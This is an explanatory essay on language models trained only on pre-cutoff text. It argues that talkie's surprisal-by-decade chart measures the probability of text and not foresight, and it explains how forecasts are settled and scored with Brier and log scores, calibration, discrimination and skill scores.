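# Telling foresight from hindsight in language models with a knowledge cutoff

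## Vintage language models and the claim that they foresee events

A vintage language model is trained only on text from before a chosen date, called its knowledge cutoff. If the makers filter the text properly, a model with a 1930 cutoff contains no account of the Second World War, so a researcher can compare its predictions about the 1940s with what happened. This has attracted people who want to know whether language models can forecast. In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented the largest vintage model they were aware of. Their announcement opened with a chart of how surprising each decade's events are to the model, which they offered as an early look at its anticipation of the future.

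The numbers on that chart are easy to misread, because they are probabilities of text.

### Probability, surprisal and bits per byte

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To write, a program picks a token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. To score a text that already exists, the program feeds the text in and reads off, at each position, the probability of the token that really does come next. The product of these is the probability of the whole text:

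P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

Products of token probabilities quickly become tiny, so researchers use logarithms. The surprisal of a piece of text is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, measured in bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The surprisal of a whole text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

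Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "The war ended.", including the full stop, the probabilities 1/8, 1/64, 1/16 and 1/2. The surprisals are 3, 6, 4 and 1 bits. They add up to 14 bits, so the sentence has a probability of 1 in 16,384, and they average 3.5 bits per token. Perplexity is two raised to that average, and it is lower when the model predicts the text better. Here it is about 11.3, equivalent to choosing among roughly eleven equally likely tokens at each step.

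Perplexity has an awkward property, which is that it depends on how a model cuts text into tokens. A second model might cut the same sentence into seven tokens and also give it 14 bits. Its perplexity would be 4, although it predicted the sentence exactly as well as the first. Bits per byte removes the problem by dividing total surprisal by the length of the text in bytes. Plain English takes one byte per character, "The war ended." has 14 of them, and both models score 1.0. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), write the same quantity as

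bits per byte = NLL / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

where NLL is the total surprisal in natural logarithms and the division by ln 2 converts it to bits.

The 1 in 16,384 is the probability that the text at this point consists of exactly these words, not the probability that any war ended.

### Evans's proposal and the models that exist

The term "vintage" comes from the talk *Vintage Large Language Models* by Owain Evans, an AI researcher. People already try to turn language models into forecasters by adding document search, step-by-step reasoning and further training. Testing whether these additions help requires questions with known answers that the model has not already read. Evans therefore proposed backtesting a model with a 2019 cutoff by asking it about the years to 2024 as if their outcomes were still unknown. He singled out the first year of the pandemic, which would test whether the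 model could predict a pandemic and whether, once evidence began to come in, it could work out what would happen next. Human forecasters at the time often got the following six months wrong.

The other half of the proposal concerned invention. A model with a 1989 cutoff could try to reinvent the web or blockchains, and one with a cutoff of 1600 could try for Newton's laws. (A better-known version, from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asks whether a model trained up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity.)

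In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that telling a modern model to pretend the year is 1930 cannot replace training a vintage one, though it would be much cheaper. Training has already fixed later events in the modern model's weights, and they argue that no prompt can fully remove them. They compare the model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot un-know the war that followed. This is a bigger problem for forecasting than for writing history, because apparent foresight in a modern model "could simply be memorized hindsight", as Luo and colleagues put it.

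Several groups have now trained models from scratch on old text. Five come up most often.

| Model | Parameters | Knowledge cutoff | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | end of 1930 | English |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | English |
| Ranke-4B (a family) | 4 billion | several, from 1913 to 1946 | English |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | English |
| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | 1840 | Classical Chinese |

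Vintage language models include TypewriterLM, built by Luo and colleagues; Ranke-4B, built by Göttlich's group in Zurich; and Lüshi-1840, built by Liu (2026). *Lüshi-1840* reports an audit that illustrates why a stated cutoff is best read as a target. That model's training books contain some material from after 1840, and their coverage of Chinese history thins out from about 1820. Evans expected something like this and thought zero leakage impossible, partly because later generations decided which old texts to keep. Later text also leaked into Talkie's training data, so the model can reproduce some details of the Second World War.

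Some models have more recent cutoffs, closer to Evans's 2019 example. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a set of pre-1918 Polish models, describes two such families: TiMaGPT, twelve small models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, and ChronoGPT, with a checkpoint for every year from 1999 to 2024. Their makers wanted forecasts that could not use information from after the cutoff. These models get far less public attention than chatbots with much older cutoffs.

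All these models are weak by present standards. Evans estimated that a strong vintage model might need 50 trillion words of training text, while talkie had 260 billion tokens. Luo and colleagues tested how much the models know about history before their cutoffs. They gave each model a short description of an event and asked for the year and some further correct detail. The chat version of talkie succeeded for 34.5% of the events, and the best version of TypewriterLM for 6.2%. A model that cannot recall most of the well-known past is an unpromising source of knowledge about the future, though a model with a poor memory for dates could still give sensible probabilities.

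### What talkie's makers measured

Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from "On This Day", a *New York Times* feature about events on each calendar date. They measured, in bits per byte, how hard each description was to predict for their 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained only on text from before 1931. They then averaged the scores by decade, from the 1840s to the 2000s, with 95% confidence intervals. The scores rise after the cutoff, most noticeably in the 1950s and 1960s, and then level off.

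The chart's caption describes "an early attempt to understand a vintage model's anticipation of the future". The body text introduces the chart as an example of how to evaluate language models' ability to predict the future. It says that planned further tests should show "with greater confidence" how much better larger models forecast and how quickly their forecasts get worse for events further ahead. Although the researchers called the attempt early, they treated the curve as a rough measure of forecasting performance. They did not report asking the model about any event, or give a probability that any event would happen.

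The idea for the measurement came from work on changes in word usage at the company Calcifer Computing. *A Model of the Language Process* (Duderstadt and Helm, 2026) describes a model trained on American English texts dated from 1990 to 2019 to follow changes such as the shift of "cell" from biology and prisons to telephones. The model's raw text probabilities were misleading. For the sentence "President [blank] made a speech today", they favoured Obama whatever the year. Each president appeared in the right term of office only after Duderstadt and Helm corrected for this built-in preference. The study does not cover events after the training data ends.

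Luo and colleagues also found this rise when they repeated the measurement on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's century timelines, scoring each description together with its year. The base version of talkie averaged 1.138 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.605 on events after it. TypewriterLM rose from 1.235 to 1.604, while Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed roughly flat across the decades. Luo and colleagues used the rise to check that the cutoff held, treating it as evidence that the models lacked information about later events.

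For a 60-byte passage, the rise from 1.138 to 1.605 bits per byte adds about 28 bits, which makes the exact wording about 270 million times less probable. Events after 1930 were not 270 million times less likely to happen than events before it, so the curve is not on the scale of event probabilities. What it does measure needs a separate analysis.

Levine and colleagues said in April 2026 that they were training a follow-up to talkie at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it that summer. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* also reported the plan. The model does not seem to have been released by early December. *Chronologic* (2026), which tested vintage and modern models on a new benchmark in September, still used the 13-billion-parameter talkie, and Liu's October survey of the field lists no larger successor.

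*Chronologic* is also the nearest thing to a new probability test of talkie, but its result could easily be mistaken for a forecasting result. It ranks models by Brier score, a standard measure of error for probabilities, and the talkie base model comes first in every category of that ranking. The probabilities are for how well candidate answers represent a past period, not for what would happen after 1930. Forecasting later events is still only a plan elsewhere too. Luo and colleagues list "Retrospective Forecasting" among future directions, and Göttlich and colleagues mention election forecasting as one aim of the groups training such models.

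### The objection from Active History

In July 2026 three doctoral students, two historians and a computer scientist, sharply criticized the project on the Canadian history site Active History. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack object that the corpus is printed English, likely dominated by white, male and elite writers, and that the chat version confidently repeats those writers' prejudices. They found no predictive capability in the released model and no documentation that would let anyone obtain predictions from it. The announcement, they write, is "devoid of evidence enabling researchers to reproduce their experiment". They also say the team assumes that if a 1930 model can predict its future, modern models can predict ours.

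Some of this goes too far. In the announcement, the team shows one chart, labels it as early and promises better tests, without claiming a proven ability to predict. Outsiders can also examine the model, because its weights are under an open licence, as Willison (2026) pointed out at the launch in a weblog note also headed *Introducing talkie*. He hoped that the training data would follow. The team has also released talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, which has the same architecture but was trained on modern web text instead of old books, so anyone can compare the two. Luo and colleagues also found a similar rise using different events.

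Polay, Farr and Jack are right on the central point because Talkie's makers have published no forecasts that anyone could try to reproduce, which is a simpler reason than missing documentation. A rise in surprisal is reproducible, but it is not a forecast. The unreleased training data also matters, because without it an outsider cannot search for the document that gave an event away. Talkie's makers do not appear to have responded publicly to the article.

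### Three different claims

Much of the confusion arises because people use "the model predicted it" to mean three different things. The German invasion of Poland in September 1939 can illustrate all three.

**Low surprise at a description.** Suppose someone who knows about the invasion writes "Germany invades Poland", and a model with a 1930 cutoff gives the sentence a low surprise score, measured in bits per byte. The person supplied the description after the event, and the model only had to score it as plausible English. The talkie chart shows averages of such scores.

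The chart has already been misreported. In September 2026, InternetUA's *Не знає про комп'ютери, але пише код* (2026), a Ukrainian news item whose title means "Knows nothing about computers but writes code", reported that researchers had tested talkie on 5,000 events from after 1930 and that the model had failed to forecast a single major catastrophe or global conflict. Many of the events came from before 1931, and the researchers had not asked for forecasts. The item's error is pessimistic about the model's foresight, but claiming that the model foresaw the war would also misread the chart as a test of forecasting.

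A vintage model asked to describe the next ten years may write a striking paragraph about a new German war over the Polish frontier. Most people who get access to a vintage chatbot try prompts like this, and Polay and colleagues note a Reddit thread in which users repeatedly prompted talkie to predict Hitler's rise. The model does produce the words in such a passage, but they are one sample from a distribution, and the next sample may be quite different. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that when 100 instances of talkie were asked what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. One answer named James Buchanan as the current president and expected Lincoln to succeed him. Because the output varies this much, a user who keeps asking and saves the best paragraph will end up with something uncanny.

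**A stated probability.** Asked in 1930 terms whether Germany and Poland will be at war before the end of 1939, the model answers 15%. Of the three outputs, only this one makes a definite claim about the event, since it implies an 85% chance of no war. A researcher can collect several hundred such answers and compare them with what happened. None of the projects described above has published a set of them for a vintage model.

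In forecasting, foresight means giving informative, calibrated probabilities for events whose outcomes the forecaster could not know. The events must also be chosen without knowledge of their outcomes. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often events happen, so about 70% of the events given a 70% probability occur. A forecaster who gives every question the same average rate can be calibrated, but those probabilities are not informative because they don't help distinguish a war year from a quiet one.

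Retrospective pattern fit is a match between a model's output and a later event, found or arranged by someone who already knew about the event. The saved paragraph about the Polish frontier is an example. So is a single low-scoring description from 1939, if a reader picks it out of the 5,000 and calls it a prediction. The talkie chart is stronger evidence than either, because it averages over all the descriptions in a decade and its makers did not search for matches. It still falls short of foresight, because it includes only events that happened and that an editor later thought worth remembering.

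A clean knowledge cutoff meets one condition of foresight, that the forecaster could not have known the outcome, but it does not settle whether an apparent prediction is foresight or a pattern found in hindsight. A user who knows what happened after 1930 can still find many apparent matches to later events in the output of a model with a perfect 1930 cutoff. A modern model that assigns probabilities to next month's election results meets the same condition without special training, because nobody knows the results yet.

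## What counts as a forecast and how to score one

Suppose a vintage model gives a 15% chance that Germany and Poland will be at war before the end of 1939. A researcher who wants to use that number as evidence needs a way to settle whether the event happened and a rule for scoring the forecast. Meteorologists and statisticians had worked out most of this by the early 1970s, and little of it depends on whether the forecaster is a person or a model.

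### Settling the question

A forecast needs a defined event, a deadline, a rule for deciding whether the event happened, and a probability given before the outcome is available to the forecaster.

The forecast "There will be another great war in Europe" has no deadline, so nobody can ever show that it was wrong. Adding "before the end of 1939" fixes that, but the researcher still needs a rule for what counts as a war. Germany invaded Poland without declaring war, so the forecast is false if the rule requires a German declaration and true if it requires fighting between the two armies. The researcher has to fix the rule before seeing the model's answers, or they may be tempted to pick the reading that suits them.

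Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau also required the possible answers to be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, meaning that exactly one must come true (Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*). "War" and "peace" don't meet this condition if an armed standoff counts as neither, but a question can meet it by offering "war, by the settlement rule" and "anything else" as the answers.

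A human forecaster can point to a dated document to show that a forecast came before the event, but a vintage model answers decades afterward, so its knowledge cutoff has to stand in for the date. If the cutoff is in doubt, we can't be sure the answer was a forecast.

Some questions never get an answer. The statistician Leonard Savage gave an example in a 1971 paper, whose last section Sono (2006) quotes at length in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*. A geologist advises a company on whether to drill for oil. If the geologist is pessimistic and the company doesn't drill, nobody finds out whether there was oil. What-if questions about history have the same problem. A model may give a probability that war would still have come if France had marched into the Rhineland in 1936, but there is no outcome to compare it with.

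### The Brier score and the log score

Brier's worry was that forecasters played the system. Under the scoring schemes of the time, it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to say anything except what they thought. For a yes/no question it is

Brier score = (q − x)²

where q is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The researcher averages this over all the questions. Lower is better: a perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Brier's own formula added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. Both versions are still in use, and a score of 0.19 on Brier's scale is 0.095 on the one used here.

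The log score is the surprisal of the outcome:

log score = −log₂(probability given to what happened)

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace it back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Lower is again better, and 50% always costs 1 bit. (A language model's surprisal on a text is a log score too, with the next token as the outcome.)

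War began before the end of 1939, so the 15% answer gets a Brier score of 0.72 and a log score of 2.74 bits. If war had not begun by then, the scores would have been 0.02 and 0.23 bits. We can learn little about the forecaster from either result alone, because events with a 15% chance do sometimes happen.

### Why honest answers score best

Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by misstating their beliefs. It is strictly proper if misstating them always makes the expected score worse. Savage thought Brier's rule was the earliest known of this kind.

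To see why the Brier score qualifies, take a forecaster who believes the probability is p and says q. The forecaster expects the event with probability p, at a cost of (1 − q)², and expects no event with probability 1 − p, at a cost of q². The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other part, (q − p)², is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so an honest forecast gives the best expected score.

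The expected log score is −p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q). Its slope in q has the same sign as q − p, so the expected score falls until q reaches p and rises after that.

The table gives the expected scores of a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. It includes the absolute error, |q − x|, which looks like an equally sensible way to measure how far a forecast is from the outcome.

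| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log score (bits) | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

According to the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a forecaster scored by absolute error should say 100% whenever they believe the probability is above one half, and 0% whenever they believe it is below. A researcher who ranked models by average absolute error would therefore favour the ones that exaggerate their confidence.

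Brier and log are two of infinitely many strictly proper scores, all of which can be understood through the same kind of graph. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster with belief p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which forms an arch that peaks at 50%. If someone always says 90%, whatever they believe, their expected score changes with p along a straight line that touches the arch at 90%. Because the arch curves downwards everywhere, the line lies above it at every other point, and a higher Brier score is worse. At a belief of 70%, for example, the line is at 0.25 and the arch is at 0.21. The strictly proper scores for yes/no questions are exactly those produced by arches that curve this way. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy proved a version of the general theorem for finitely many outcomes in 1956, and Gneiting and Raftery completed it half a century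 later.

A proper score only encourages honest probabilities from forecasters who want the best expected score. In *Who has the best probabilities*, MacKay (2025) describes football prediction tournaments in the mathematics department at York. He was leading the first one with a few games to go and switched to more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, so that he could not lose. Players just behind the leader have the opposite incentive, because an exaggerated forecast might win them the tournament. A developer who wants first place in a crowded ranking of models has the same reason to exaggerate.

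### Calibration and discrimination

An average Brier score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination, in one number. Discrimination is the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated the two in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973).

Put all the questions that got the same probability into one group. In group k, the forecaster said q_k on n_k questions, and a fraction f_k of those events happened. Over all N questions, the fraction that happened is f, the base rate. Then

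average Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k(q_k − f_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k(f_k − f)² + f(1 − f)

or, in words, calibration error minus discrimination plus base-rate uncertainty. (Murphy's names for them are reliability, resolution and uncertainty.)

The formula follows from the identity in the honesty proof. Within a group, the average of (q_k − x)² is (q_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k). Averaged over all forecasts, the first term is the calibration error. The second is f(1 − f) minus the spread of the group frequencies around f, and that spread is the discrimination.

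Suppose Anna forecasts twenty events. She gives ten of them a 20% chance, and one happens. She gives the other ten a 70% chance, and seven happen. The base rate is 8 out of 20, or 0.4.

- Calibration error: (10 × 0.1² + 10 × 0²) / 20 = 0.005
- Discrimination: (10 × 0.3² + 10 × 0.3²) / 20 = 0.09
- Base-rate uncertainty: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

Her average Brier score is 0.005 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.155. Here she is with three other people who answered the same questions.

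| Forecaster | Answer where 1 in 10 happened | Answer where 7 in 10 happened | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 70% | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.155 |
| Ben | 5% | 95% | 0.033 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.183 |
| Clara | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 |
| David | 70% | 20% | 0.305 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.455 |

A forecaster who states the base rate every time has no calibration error and no discrimination. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) remarks that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative. Good calibration alone therefore does not show that a model has foresight.

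Ben sorts the questions exactly as Anna does, but his probabilities are too extreme. David sorts them just as well, but in reverse. Savage imagined an extreme version of David, a "perfect fool" who always gives a tiny probability to what happens and never to anything else. This person would be as useful as someone omniscient, as long as nobody took the stated opinions at face value.

The difference matters because, as the weather researchers Zhu and Ebert note, statistical correction can always fix calibration in principle but cannot improve discrimination. If David's record shows that events he gives 70% happen 10% of the time, and events he gives 20% happen 70% of the time, a researcher can replace his forecasts with those rates, and his score drops to 0.15, slightly better than Anna's. No correction can add discrimination to Clara's forecasts. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier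 score decomposition* defines both terms by the effect of correction. Calibration error is how much a perfect correction would improve a forecaster's score (for Anna, 0.155 − 0.15), and discrimination is how far the corrected forecasts beat the base rate (0.24 − 0.15). In a real test, the researcher has to derive the correction from other questions, since otherwise they are using the answers to improve the forecasts.

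Forecasters can be good at telling likely events from unlikely ones and still give inaccurate probabilities. In a series of 85 actual rain forecasts in Brier's paper, rain became steadily more common as the stated probability went up, but it rained on only about half of the occasions when the forecasters had said 80% or more.

Small groups can make the discrimination term misleadingly high. If a forecaster gives twenty different probabilities to twenty questions, each group contains one question. Each event either happened or didn't, so every f_k is 0 or 1 and the discrimination term reaches its maximum, even if the forecaster picked the numbers at random. Researchers usually avoid this by pooling similar answers, such as everything from 60% to 80%. The three terms then add up to the average score only approximately, unless every question in a pool gets the same probability.

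### Comparing with a baseline

Whether 0.155 is a good score depends on the questions. If the events happen half the time, a forecaster who always states the base rate scores 0.25, so a score of 0.20 shows some ability. If the events happen only 5% of the time, always stating the base rate scores 0.0475, so a score of 0.08 looks impressive but is worse than the base rate alone would achieve.

Forecasters deal with this by computing a skill score:

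skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score / baseline's average score)

A perfect forecaster gets 1, the baseline gets 0, and anyone worse than the baseline gets a negative number. Against a baseline of always saying 40%, Anna's skill is 0.35, Ben's is 0.24 and David's is −0.90.

The choice of baseline affects how good a forecaster looks, and nobody knew the base rate of the test questions when the forecasts were due. Brier noticed this with ten sample forecasts, which scored 0.19 on his 0-to-2 scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so always forecasting a 30% chance of rain would have scored 0.42, while using a long-run rate of 20% would have scored 0.44. For a model with a 1930 cutoff, the equivalent of the long-run rate is how often such events happened before 1931, for instance how often neighbouring European countries went to war in a ten-year period. That baseline is also easy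 to produce, so losing to it reflects badly on a forecaster.

Skill scores have two weaknesses. First, they do not make results on different sets of questions comparable. MacKay concludes that scores cannot be compared fairly across tournaments with different events, because rescaling to a common baseline also rescales the differences that come from skill. Second, a skill score is generally not proper, even when the underlying score is, because the baseline's score in the denominator depends on the outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery add that Murphy found the gain from dishonest answers to be negligible when there are many independent forecasts. Using the difference between the forecaster's and the baseline's average scores avoids this second problem, because the forecaster cannot change the baseline's score.

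### Where the two scores disagree

The largest disagreement is over confident mistakes. This is what a forecaster scores on an event that does not happen:

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 10.0 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score penalizes a wrong forecast made with complete certainty only slightly more than one made at 99%. The log score gives such a forecast an infinite penalty, so a single one makes the forecaster's average infinitely bad, however well they do on the other questions. MacKay compares this to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play. A researcher can prevent this by limiting answers to a range such as 0.1% to 99.9%, but should announce the limits beforehand because they affect the ranking.

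Rare events show the same difference between the Brier and log scores. If an event has a true chance of 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who says 1 in a million has an expected Brier score only about 0.1% worse than one who gives the true chance, but an expected log score about 75% worse. Even with the log score, detecting the error takes a lot of data. Over a hundred such questions, there is a 90% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the one-in-a-million forecaster does better on both scores.

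Savage doubted whether anyone could check very small probabilities. His reading suggested about two sets of quadruplets in a million American births, which birth records could test. But an expert asked about a particular Mrs Smith would consider that she is a twin and very young. There are too few similar mothers to test the expert's estimate, and a forecast of a world war has the same problem.

With more than two possible outcomes, the scores can disagree about ordinary forecasts too. MacKay's example is a match between Brazil and Ghana. One player gives 50% to a Brazilian win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. Brazil wins. The log score prefers the player who said 55%, but the Brier score prefers the one who said 50%, because it also depends on how the forecaster divided the rest between things that did not happen. McCutcheon (2019), in *In favor of logarithmic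 scoring*, shows that the log score is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability of what did happen. (For yes/no questions the issue disappears, since the probability of "yes" fixes the probability of "no".)

For a few hundred yes/no questions, the Brier score is steadier than the log score because no single answer can dominate the average. The log score is still worth computing because it penalizes near-certain wrong answers much more heavily.

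### Why the list must include things that did not happen

If every event on a list happened, every x equals 1 and the average Brier score is the average of (q − 1)². The log score on each event is −log₂ q. Both scores are zero, the best possible, only if every q is 100%. Someone who answers "100%" to every question without reading any of them therefore gets a perfect score.

Switching to another proper score will not help. Gneiting and Raftery show that, under any strictly proper rule for yes/no questions, the score on an event that happened always improves as the stated probability rises. Murphy's formula leads to the same conclusion. If everything happened, then f and every f_k equal 1, so discrimination and uncertainty are zero for every forecaster, because there are no non-events to distinguish from events.

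Such a list can be badly misleading. Suppose an expert forecasts 1,000 events, of which 120 happen. The expert gives 100 of them a 75% chance, and 75 of those happen, and gives the other 900 a 5% chance, and 45 of those happen.

| Forecaster | Brier score, all 1,000 questions | Brier score, only the 120 that happened |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Always the base rate, 12% | 0.11 | 0.77 |
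| Always 100% | 0.88 | 0 |

The expert is perfectly calibrated and clearly the best of the three on the full set, but the worst forecaster scores best on the shorter list of 120 events. The expert gave a 5% chance to each of 900 possible events, and 45 of them happened, so 5% was right. Someone who looked only at the 120 events would see those 45 but not the 855 that didn't happen, and might report that the expert had missed more than a third of what was coming.

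Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, concludes that evaluators should group cases by what the forecaster said and then look at what happened. If they instead start from what happened and look back at the forecasts, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will look biased. This approach also favors people who predict a financial crisis every year, because they get media attention when a crisis comes and nobody checks their forecasts for the years without one.

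Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, tested this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each partly predictable and partly random. One forecaster knew the predictable part and gave the correct range of possibilities. An "extremist" also knew it but deliberately shifted every forecast up by two and a half standard deviations. Over all the outcomes, the correct forecaster had an average log score of 1.22 and the extremist had 5.90, where lower is better. When they kept only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, with 1.88 against 2.30.

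The reversal disappeared in their simulations when outcomes were predictable enough, but few people would consider world history that predictable. If every answer on a list is "yes", even an omniscient forecaster can only tie with one who always says 100%.

Leaving out only some of the non-events distorts the scores less, but still distorts them. Lerch and colleagues cite a theorem that gives the size of the effect: if each kind of outcome carries a different weight, the best answer is the honest probability multiplied by those weights and rescaled. Suppose a list keeps every event that happened and one in ten of those that did not. A forecaster who believes 10% will then do best by answering

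0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 53%

That is a reasonable estimate of the chance that an event happened given that it is on the list, but it is no longer a forecast.

A researcher who cares mostly about catastrophes can focus on them without dropping the quiet years. Lerch and colleagues describe weighted scores that emphasize extreme outcomes but remain proper, because they still penalize forecasts of catastrophes that never come. The correct forecaster again scored better than the extremist under these scores.

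The "On This Day" events all happened, so even with an actual probability from talkie for each one, the list could not separate a model with foresight from one that gives every event a high probability. The list would also need questions whose answer turned out to be no, such as whether Britain and the United States would go to war with each other before 1940.

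## What a low surprise score measures

The talkie chart plots surprisals, which are log scores. The log score is strictly proper, but the outcome it scores here is a piece of text.

### A proper score for text

Suppose that in writing from before 1931, the word after "Germany invades" is "Belgium" 60% of the time, "France" 25% of the time, "Poland" 1% of the time and something else in the remaining cases. If the true shares are p and a model gives the probabilities q, its expected surprisal on the next word is

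Σ p(w) × (−log₂ q(w)) = H(p) + D(p, q)

H(p) depends only on how varied the writing is. D(p, q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The honesty argument for yes/no forecasts works the same way, with two outcomes instead of a whole vocabulary. Training lowers the average surprisal, so it pushes the model towards giving "Poland" a probability of 1%.

That 1% reflects what people had written by 1930, much of it about 1914. It would still be the best answer even if a German attack on Poland in 1939 were already certain but nobody had written about it.

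Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings and distinguishes it from whatever people hope to measure with it. The paper is about reading, where psycholinguists use surprisal to predict how hard a word is to process. Beyond a certain size, models that predicted text better matched human reading times worse, though psycholinguists had assumed for years that a better model of the text would also be a better model of the reader. A model can improve as a predictor of text and get worse as a measure of something else, so anyone who uses surprisal to measure foresight has to show that lower surprisal goes with better foresight.

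### Splitting the surprisal of a description

Call the event E and the exact text of its description D. The probability that both occur can be written in two ways:

P(E) × P(D given E) = P(D) × P(E given D)

If people only ever write this description when the event has happened, P(E given D) is 1. Taking logarithms then gives

surprisal of the description = surprisal of the event + surprisal of that wording, given the event

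The wording term covers the decision to write about an event at all, as well as vocabulary and grammar. A sensible forecaster in 1930 would have been certain that the sun would rise on 3 June 1931, but "The sun rose on 3 June 1931" is still a very improbable sentence because hardly anyone would bother to write it.

A researcher can remove part of this surprise by supplying context. Luo and colleagues put "What do you think about the following event:" before each description and scored only what came after it, so the model did not have to predict that an event was coming. They also scored a closing phrase that gave the year, so some of the rise in surprise they measured may come from the year itself, because books from before 1913 rarely mention 1987.

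Linguists draw a similar distinction for grammar. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue that the probability of a sentence depends on how likely anyone is to express that message and on whether they express it grammatically. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, gave a lower surprisal to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", because people rarely write about several moons. In tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, raw probability separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones poorly unless the two sentences meant nearly the same thing. By the same logic, no cut-off in bits per byte will separate events that a model predicted from events that it did not, though comparing near-identical sentences can help.

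The split rests on the assumption that only true events get described. Without it there is a third term:

surprisal of the description = surprisal of the event + surprisal of the wording, given the event − surprisal of the event, given the description

H. G. Wells published *The War of the Worlds* in 1898, so "Martians land in Surrey" may well have a fairly low surprise score in a vintage English model. The event term is very large, but the existence of the sentence hardly makes a landing more likely, so the last term is nearly as large and almost cancels it. Speculation has a similar but smaller effect. If only one in eight texts that report a German invasion of Poland is true, and the rest are novels, warnings and war games, the description's surprise score is 3 bits lower than the simple split implies.

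The description must also identify the right event. *Wieszcz-XIX* reports that the largest of its pre-1918 Polish models, given a prompt about when the Berlin Wall fell, continued with 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. For the heaviest fighting of the Warsaw Uprising in 1944, it gave 1830 or 1831, the date of an earlier uprising in the same city. A low score on a sentence about "the Warsaw Uprising" could come entirely from what the model learned about the earlier one.

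Even when these assumptions hold, the model gives only the total surprisal, so we can't tell from a single score how much of it is due to the event.

### How little the event weighs

An 80-byte description, about a dozen words long, has a total surprise of 112 bits if it scores 1.4 bits per byte. If the event had a probability of 50%, it accounts for 1 of those bits and the wording for the other 111. In the table, the wording stays fixed and only the probability of the event changes.

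| Event probability | Surprisal of the event (bits) | Surprisal of the description (bits) | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 112.0 | 1.40 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 114.3 | 1.43 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 117.6 | 1.47 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 121.0 | 1.51 |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 | 130.9 | 1.64 |

Going from a 50% chance to a 1% chance is a large change for a forecaster, but it adds only 5.6 bits of surprise, or 0.07 bits per byte. For the same reason, the event's probability can't be reliably recovered from the score. That would require subtracting the 111 bits due to wording, and an error of just 1% in that figure would change the resulting probability by a factor of more than two.

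An unfamiliar name can add as much to a surprise score as the event itself. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) looked at words that became common only after its model's training period, such as "Novichok" and "Ardern". The first time such a word appeared in an article, its perplexity was 695, compared with 22 for words in general. The difference is about 5 bits, nearly as much as lowering an event's probability from 50% to 1% would add.

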